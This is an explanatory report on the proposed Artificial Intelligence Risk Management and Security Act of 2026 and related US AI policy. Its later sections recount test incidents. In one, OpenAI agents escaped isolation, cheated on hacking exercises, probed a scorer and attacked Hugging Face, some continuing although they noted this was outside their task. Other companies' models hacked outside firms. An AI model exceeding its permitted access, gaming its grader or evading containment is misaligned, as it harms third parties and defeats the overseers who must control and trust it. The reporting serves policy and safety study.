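# The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026

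## What the bill is and what federal law already provided

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 is a bill by three Democratic US senators, Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. It would create an AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Those companies would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place and report safety and security incidents, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The bill has not become law. Warner asked the Senate to pass it on 29 September 2026, before it had a number, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. This first attempt to pass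 the bill had already failed when October coverage, such as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, presented it as newly introduced.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without debate or a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection is therefore weak evidence of how many senators oppose a bill.

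Among the bill's sponsors, Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a title that goes to the senior member from the minority party, and he comes to AI largely through national security. Schatz is a senior member of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026), and Kim sits on the same committee, which would most naturally have considered the bill. Cruz, who blocked the bill on the Senate floor, is the committee's chairman, according to a U.S. Senate roster. His chairmanship ends in January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate with a 56–44 majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

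### Terms and institutions

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Lawmakers do not agree on where the frontier begins. California, New York and Illinois define it by computing power, while President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of a model's hacking ability. A House draft from the same month is aimed mainly at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. A company can calculate in advance how much computing power a training run will use, but it has to test a model to learn what it can do, and if the test is classified, it has to ask the government for the result.

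WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) defines an AI agent as a software system that performs tasks without needing a person to supervise it. An agent with access to a computer network can do harm itself, whereas a chatbot that produces dangerous instructions does harm only if somebody follows them. This was much of Schatz's case for the bill. In an interview for Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026), he argued that agents were already getting loose and causing real damage, and that the companies building them should not be the ones to regulate them.

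Pre-release testing means examining a model before the public can use it, to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the restrictions a developer has placed on a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), before the AI company launched Fable 5 in 2026, it had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It also said that every safeguard in the industry was open to narrower jailbreaks. Even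 after thorough testing, much therefore depends on monitoring the model once it is released.

Such testing requires pre-release access to models, and the part of the government with the most experience of this is already in the Commerce Department. Commerce is the cabinet department for trade and industry, and also administers export controls on sensitive technology. One of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which works with developers on testing their models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the Center, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It has no basis in statute, so a later secretary could presumably remake or close it just as easily.

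NIST had already signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, identifies two weaknesses in those agreements: they did not make the testing transparent to the public, and they did not include every frontier developer. The Warner–Schatz–Kim bill would make this voluntary access mandatory.

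### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

The closest thing to a federal review system before the bill was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where an existing statute allows it, and this one does not try to bind them. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with Commerce and several White House offices.

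The first was a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework for AI developers, who can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let defenders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, use a powerful hacking tool on their own systems before attackers can use it against them.

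The order's 30-day period is a maximum and ends when the developer shares the model with its chosen partners, which may be some time before public release, whereas the bill's 45-day period is a minimum and ends at release. The order is also narrower because its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify on the ground that it was very useful to someone making a biological weapon.

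Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This limits how agencies may interpret the order, but Congress could still impose such a requirement by statute.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the arrangement could fall short if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for a covered model were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that if agencies collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats in one place, that place becomes a target. The order did not define a covered frontier model. It relied on existing funds, although it called for a new clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

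Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, even though it was formally voluntary. The Congressional Research Service placed it in a longer series of voluntary evaluations and partnerships, and noted that some of its tasks resembled those in President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump had rescinded on his first day back in office. The Service thought the emphasis had moved from AI safety (whether a model's behaviour reflects human values) towards AI security (protection against threats such as cyberattacks). Most importantly for the bill, neither account identifies anything in the order that a company could not decline.

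The administration reportedly finished the framework on time, at the start of August. It did not say publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

### The Commerce directive of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration sent Anthropic an export control directive covering its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under export controls, a company may need a licence before it sends sensitive technology abroad, and the rules can also treat sharing that technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched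 both models off for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

Commerce's reasons for acting are less clear, since the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The risk analysts at RANE (2026) relayed a more alarming account, in which Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report on a jailbreak of Mythos 5 that threatened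 national security, and the White House had grown worried about Chinese access. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the government had not disclosed its grounds when it acted, so outsiders had no good way to choose between the two accounts.

Anthropic complied but objected to recalling a commercial model over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company said the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

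Private negotiations lasted eighteen days. On 26 June Commerce allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted Lutnick's letter, which confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, even for a "deemed export" (a transfer to a foreigner on US soil). In return, DW reported, Anthropic had agreed among other things to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. Fortune (2026) quoted the word but did not explain what had changed in the model. Commerce left open the possibility of reimposing controls, stating that it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

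The same month, the administration got a similar result from OpenAI without issuing a directive. It asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so on 26 June.

The episode shows that existing powers were poorly suited to the task. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. A developer that could verify citizenship would presumably have kept serving US users. Export law let Commerce act within an afternoon, but it provided no settled test for when a model is too dangerous to release.

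Warner took up the complaint at the beginning of August in a letter to senior officials, which he signed along with four other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff. In the letter, included in Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the senators acknowledged that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. But they objected that Commerce had used a rarely invoked authority without public standards and had settled the matter out of public view. They asked which laws the administration was relying on, how a company could rebut a finding, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that posed an unacceptable risk. They also asked for the legal basis for any changes to a model that officials had requested informally while a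 company faced an export control.

Much of the letter concerns China. The senators argued that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will still be available next week will hedge by adopting Chinese ones. As evidence, they cited a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price is weak evidence of what customers did, and the senators gave no figures for users or contracts that moved. But the argument about unpredictability does not really depend on the share price, and it explains why a senator who wanted stricter oversight of AI also criticised the government for acting against an AI company. Warner and his colleagues concluded that a rigorous and predictable review process "requires a statutory framework". Neither Schatz nor Kim signed the letter, but the bill they wrote with Warner is an attempt at such a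 framework.

### The state laws and preemption

While federal review stayed voluntary, three states made some duties compulsory. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (S.B. 315). All three laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California set the pattern, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's law also lacks the whistleblower protections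 that most such frameworks contain, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois was the first state to require an independent outside audit every year. CSIS finds four pillars in frontier AI laws: a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These do not include handing an unreleased model to government testers, which is the central duty in the Warner–Schatz–Kim bill.

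These laws are at stake in the argument over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law on the same matter. The White House wants one national set of rules and says that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI, partly by threatening to withhold federal funds. But such an order can only put pressure on the states, and the administration needs Congress to override their laws. Any federal AI bill is therefore a chance to ask for preemption, and Cruz raised the state laws when he objected to Warner's bill.

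The effect of preemption depends on what replaces the state rules and on how much the clause covers. People in Illinois would lose little under a federal law with audits as strict as their state's, but a weaker law would remove a safeguard they already have. The House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would suspend for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, and it defines development as what a developer does before deployment. Much of what the three states require, including the safety frameworks, applies at that stage. State laws on the use of a model after deployment would remain in force, as would general laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection.

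Schatz and Kim, two of the bill's sponsors, had already opposed Trump's December order. In March 2026 Schatz led a group of six senators, including Kim, in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop the order from taking effect. Schatz said then that Congress had a responsibility to get the technology right, but that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest in the meantime".

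## Warner's earlier AI security bills, 2024 to July 2026

Warner introduced his first AI security bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S.4230), on 1 May 2024 with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus with him. The bill gave instructions to federal agencies but imposed no duties on AI companies, which could choose whether to take part.

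The senators thought the government's system for tracking software flaws was poorly suited to AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors a programme that numbers publicly known flaws, and NIST collects them in its National Vulnerability Database. Most are coding mistakes that a patch can correct. But if an attacker has slipped corrupted examples into a model's training data, there may be no faulty code to patch. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* gave both agencies 180 days to start adapting their systems to such weaknesses, and to develop separate procedures where the existing ones did not work. The database already had problems unrelated to AI. Warminsky reported in *It's time to rethink the national vulnerabilities database for the AI era* that NIST had warned users to expect backlogs that year.

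The bill would also have given NIST a year to build a public database of AI incidents from voluntary reports by companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics. It defined a safety incident as any event that raised the risk of physical or psychological harm, or of danger to life, health, property or the environment. A security incident was one that made it easier for outsiders to manipulate an AI system or extract information about how it worked. The database would have included near misses, and NIST would have removed the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named.

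Lastly, the bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The center would have run a test-bed, a secure computing environment where researchers could study companies' proprietary models, but only with the companies' consent.

IBM, the technology trade association ITI, and the advocacy group Center for AI Policy supported the bill, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024). IBM praised the senators for building on existing voluntary mechanisms. The bill never left the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Votes* lists it as dead.

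### The part that became law

In June 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee, which Warner then chaired, put the NSA center into another bill, the annual intelligence authorization. This version kept the test-bed almost word for word, according to *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. Congress enacted the center that December but dropped the test-bed and an instruction to coordinate with NIST's AI Safety Institute. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) directs the center mainly to write guidance on defending AI systems against attack and to promote secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The NSA's director may close the center after three years but must first explain the decision to Congress's intelligence committees.

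In a March 2026 statement, Warner said that the Intelligence Committee had twice passed provisions requiring national security agencies to prepare for threats from advanced AI, and that Trump's allies in Congress had killed them both times (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The missing test-bed is consistent with his complaint, but the successive texts do not show who removed it.

Congress gave the center another task in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces the amendment, which required the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI technology from theft by hostile states. Cooperation with companies remained voluntary, so the center still had no power to examine a model unless its developer offered it.

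### The July 2026 package

Warner proposed to change that on 21 July 2026, when he announced a package of six new bills called "A Framework for America's AI Future". He was running for re-election in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* reported that he had made AI a defining issue of his campaign but had rejected calls for a moratorium on building data centres.

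Five of the bills dealt with other subjects. One would make data centres disclose their energy and water use and would tie a tax break to green building standards. Another would pay for retraining workers by limiting the same tax break. A third would regulate AI agents that act for consumers, a fourth would stop federal agencies from buying models that can generate child sexual abuse material, and a fifth would fund faster doctoral programmes. The sixth bill was the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026 (S.5061), the July bill.

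In his speech, Warner argued that AI models useful for scientific discovery could also find software flaws and automate cyberattacks, or fall into hostile hands (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). He said the most advanced systems therefore needed a higher standard of security than "an ordinary software update". Two days later, he told Virginia reporters that an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Belmore, *Warner unveils AI legislative package*, 2026). Warner compared testing AI models before release to safety rules for drugs and cars.

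That comparison makes the July bill sound stricter than it is. A drug company needs government approval before it can sell a new drug, and a carmaker has to meet federal safety standards. The July bill has no approval step and no safety standard that a model must meet.

### Which models the July bill would cover

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* defines a frontier model as any model, or system of several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The definition sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a small firm with an unusually dangerous model would have the same duties as a large one.

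The words "could be modified" matter because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else may be able to undo that training. Without those words, a developer could argue that its safeguards took the model outside the law. But the text does not define how much modification counts. Further training can make many models better at hacking or biology, so a broad reading could cover models that nobody would call frontier models today.

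The AI Risk Board, which Commerce would set up inside NIST, would have to make this definition specific enough for companies to apply. The directors of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce secretary would also appoint people from outside government, including technical experts who work for AI developers, experts who do not, and specialists in evaluating models. The bill does not fix the number of outside members, so their influence on the board would depend largely on the secretary.

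Members would serve for up to three years, could serve a second term, and would elect their own chair. They would need top-secret clearances and would have to disclose their financial ties. They could not take part in a decision that would "directly and materially benefit" them or their employers. Some developers' employees might therefore have to miss one of the board's most important votes, on how capable a model must be to count as a frontier model, because a higher threshold could exempt their employers from the law.

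The board would have two main duties. The first is to develop a process of technical evaluations for deciding which capabilities, alone or in combination, amount to high performance at dangerous tasks. The second is to write best practices for developers, covering:

- a standard format for model cards, the documents in which developers publish technical details of their systems
- cybersecurity
- methods for assessing the risk from employees with access to a model
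- the money and other resources a developer should devote to safety and security research

The board would have to revisit this work periodically, but developers would not have to follow the best practices. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the board as an advisory committee. The AI Safety Board in the later Warner–Schatz–Kim bill, by contrast, could set enforceable standards.

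Commerce would have 90 days to establish the board, which would have to meet within 120 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for the evaluations and does not delay the developers' duties until the evaluations are ready. A company releasing a model soon after enactment would have to decide for itself whether the law applied. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding advised companies near the threshold to be ready to document how they reached that decision.

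### Twenty-one days with the NSA

A provider would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it "into interstate or foreign commerce". Access would include the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) and the files and software needed to run it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's control.

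Access to the weights would allow much deeper testing than sending the model questions over the internet. Testers could, for instance, retrain the model to see whether its safeguards survive. But if developers complied by sending the NSA a copy, the weights could be stolen from the NSA as well as from the developer. The access clause does not say how the NSA must protect the weights, how long it may keep them or what else it may do with the model. The last omission matters because the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computer systems, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with that.

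The July bill would also revive the test-bed that Congress left out in 2024. Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that build or maintain their information systems, could use it to find out how a new model might affect those systems before the model is released. Researchers would get subsidised access, and federal agencies would pay the cost of their own. The 2024 bill required a company's consent for outside testing of its model, but the new test-bed provisions do not. They still include an instruction to use computing resources provided under Biden's October 2023 order, which has been rescinded.

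The NSA's director would then share guidance based on the tests. The guidance could cover threats to the model itself or ways foreign governments might use it for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. The developer could ignore the guidance and release the model. King & Spalding called the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

If the NSA found on the twentieth day that a model could help attackers shut down a power grid, nothing in the July bill would stop the developer from releasing it the next day. To block the release, an administration would need other legal authority, perhaps export controls like those Commerce used against Anthropic in June.

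Warner's summary describes a mandatory testing process led by the NSA. The bill makes access mandatory, but it does not expressly require the agency to test every model it receives or to finish within the 21 days. King & Spalding noted that the bill does not specify what happens if the tests take longer, how disagreements over the results would be settled, or how a company would take part in a classified review.

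The July bill's duty to give the NSA access depends on a model's entry into commerce, so it would probably not apply to internal use. By Warner's own account, the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The bill would probably not have required OpenAI to give the NSA that model before the test, so his example was a better argument for regulating internal use than for the bill he had just introduced.

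The bill does not define "introduces" or "provider" either, so it is unclear whether the 21-day period would have to come before a limited release to selected partners, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June. A cloud company that offers customers someone else's model might also count as a provider.

### The registry and voluntary incident reports

NIST would have 90 days to create a registry of frontier models, and providers would have to register each model before introducing it into commerce. NIST's rules would let providers attest that they had submitted a model to the NSA's test-bed. They would also let providers contest the need to register. The bill creates no equivalent way to contest the more burdensome duty to give the NSA access.

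Incident reporting would remain voluntary, as in 2024. Warner said he had modelled the system on aviation, where companies report problems so that others can learn from them before an accident happens. NIST would review the reports, look for each incident's causes and publish suitable cases in an anonymised database. It would have to consult the developer or provider before publishing information about a safety incident.

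The information companies reported would be exempt from public disclosure, and they would not lose trade secret protection by sharing it. The incident section does not give them immunity from lawsuits, but the bill does protect certain companies from being sued for sharing information under a separate NSA programme on foreign threats to AI supply chains. A developer worried about liability would therefore have more reason to share evidence of foreign spying than to report that its own model had caused harm.

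The July bill also narrows the definition of an incident. An event would have to "materially" increase a risk, and the bill drops the 2024 wording on physical or psychological harm. Physical injury would still count as a danger to life or health. NIST's reading of "health" might determine whether a chatbot worsening a user's mental illness would count. NIST would have 180 days to publish nonbinding examples of a material increase in risk.

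Other changes from 2024 reflect how much better AI had become at finding flaws in ordinary software. The earlier bill was mainly about weaknesses in AI systems. The July bill also covers those, but AI was finding so many flaws in other software that the bill would require NIST to plan a reform of the National Vulnerability Database and start using AI to describe the flaws. Agencies would have to review the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw it knows about or keep it secret for its own use. Keeping a flaw secret is riskier if an adversary's AI can soon find the same one, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to report on whether this changes the case for disclosure.

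### The daily fine

If NIST's director determined that a provider had released a frontier model without giving the NSA the required access, the director would notify the Attorney General. Before taking enforcement action, the Attorney General would have to notify the provider and give it seven calendar days to comply. To comply, the provider would have to both withdraw the model from the market and give the NSA access to it.

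After that, the provider would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A company that kept its model on the market for 30 days after the seven-day period would owe at least $3 million. The fine could be higher, because the bill does not clearly exclude earlier days. If the model had been available for 20 days before the notice, counting those days and the seven-day period would make the fine at least $5.7 million for 57 days.

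The bill sets no maximum penalty, so a court could presumably impose more than the minimum. At the minimum rate, a violation lasting a full year would cost $36.5 million. That is 7.3 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the June House draft begins to apply to most developers. For the largest developers, it is a much smaller share.

The fine applies only to violations of the access duty. *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, describes the fine as also covering companies that fail to register, but the bill's penalty clause does not mention registration. The bill would give the Attorney General a general duty to enforce the registry, but it states no penalty for companies that ignore the registry.

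The clause also has a strange way of counting days, because the fine runs for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. Under the part of the bill that creates this guidance, it is meant to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and the NSA has no deadline for issuing it. "Voluntary" may mean only that a company can disregard the guidance after receiving it, but even then the size of a fine could depend on how quickly the NSA worked. If a company in violation gave the NSA its model late and kept selling it while waiting 60 days for guidance, it could owe $6 million for those days alone.

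A company that gave access on time should owe nothing, even if the NSA never issued any guidance, because the penalty applies only to companies that violate the access duty. But the bill does not define what counts as having "obtained" guidance, or whether general advice to the whole industry would be enough. It also does not specify when a company that withdrew its model to comply could put it back on sale. The wording may be left over from an earlier design in which the NSA had to clear each model, though nothing in the text confirms this.

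A developer might be unable to withdraw an open-weight model from commerce within seven days, because anyone can download and run such a model. The developer could take down its own copy of the weights, but it could not recall the copies on other people's computers. The fine covers only a model "controlled by" the violator, so the developer could argue that it no longer controlled those copies. A court would have to decide whether that argument defeated the fine.

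### Reception

The July bill had less visible support than its predecessor. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, named supporters for the data centre, workforce and doctoral training bills, but none for the July bill. It also named none for the bills on AI agents and abusive images, so the omission does not show that AI companies or safety groups opposed mandatory access. King & Spalding reported that leading AI companies were instead proposing that a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, supervise safety standards.

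Tillis, Warner's former Republican partner, did not join him on the July bill, which still had no cosponsors in late August, according to PRIA. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* shows that the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee. The 2024 bill had died in that committee, which Cruz now chaired. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before the session ended, but that Congress might take up the same issues in 2027.

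## The incidents and warnings of summer 2026

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in that Warner described to Virginia reporters in July began as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. The company left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the most the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Some got past both restrictions, and by 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

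All of this happened during internal testing. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to the family that OpenAI had given to vetted partners in June, but the main attacker was a more capable research model that nobody outside the company had used. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and added a week later that it had never intended to release the research model. A duty that depends on release might therefore never have applied to that model.

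OpenAI then gave access to three outside researchers: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

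Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit did not let anyone in. They soon worked out the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI had first reported that they did it to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own version of the scorer never checked how the agents got their answers, so they could have passed days earlier with the ones they already had.

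Nobody had told the models to attack another company. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued, while a few refused to take part. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training, during which this kind of cheating had become more common and had earned rewards. It also found that 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

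In its account, OpenAI acknowledged its own failures. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was and let the tests resume. The company had monitoring software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimated that the version it was using by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

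Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, which left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company went public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI dates its discovery to a security alert on 19 July, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reported instead that OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face "weeks later", but this is hard to reconcile with the dates, since OpenAI admitted its role ten days after the main attack began. Even by OpenAI's account, about a week passed before it noticed what its agents had done.

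The damage was small for an attack of this size. The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot", isolated the research model and paused part of its training work.

METR's investigation was only partly independent. The researchers took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They had six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the text, but METR said that any important removals were noted. METR also acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some drafting and editing decisions. An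 investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic searched its records and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. In early September it added a fourth case, from January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that the AI agent Anthropic had used to search about 141,000 test transcripts missed some in which a model had internet access. Meta disclosed a similar hack on 5 August. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

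The incidents at the three companies were not fully independent. *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, an Associated Press chronology carried by Boston 25 News, connects all three developers to Irregular, a startup that runs security tests for AI companies. Meta blamed a misconfigured test that accidentally gave its model internet access, and Irregular described this as the same fault that Anthropic had reported a week earlier. Anthropic's models were also working from a fictional scenario that told them to break into another machine, so a model that hacked a real company may have been following its instructions against the wrong target. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of their isolation, and some had recognised that they were attacking an outside company.

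### The September warnings

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

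The warnings became much blunter on 8 September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives voiced this fear privately but softened it for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). PBS quoted him accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

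Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time current employees backed the one who left. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and there is no record of comparable events to check it against. His remark about the missing plan is easier to assess, since he leads that work.

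Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. This had sped up progress since about the start of the summer, and progress could outrun people's ability to understand the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He granted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over computers across the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

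That forecast assumes that capabilities keep rising quickly and that safeguards do not catch up. OpenAI's evidence gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. The company found that the instructions and software it used for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same exercises more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI had deliberately left such safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability, and other tests of that kind would carry the same risk unless the models remained isolated from outside systems.

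Amodei was not asking companies to stop training models, although some news reports described his proposal as a pause. His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's. They would examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products, and would report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
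- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether they kept to it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and called on governments to require them at other companies. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two could be useful.

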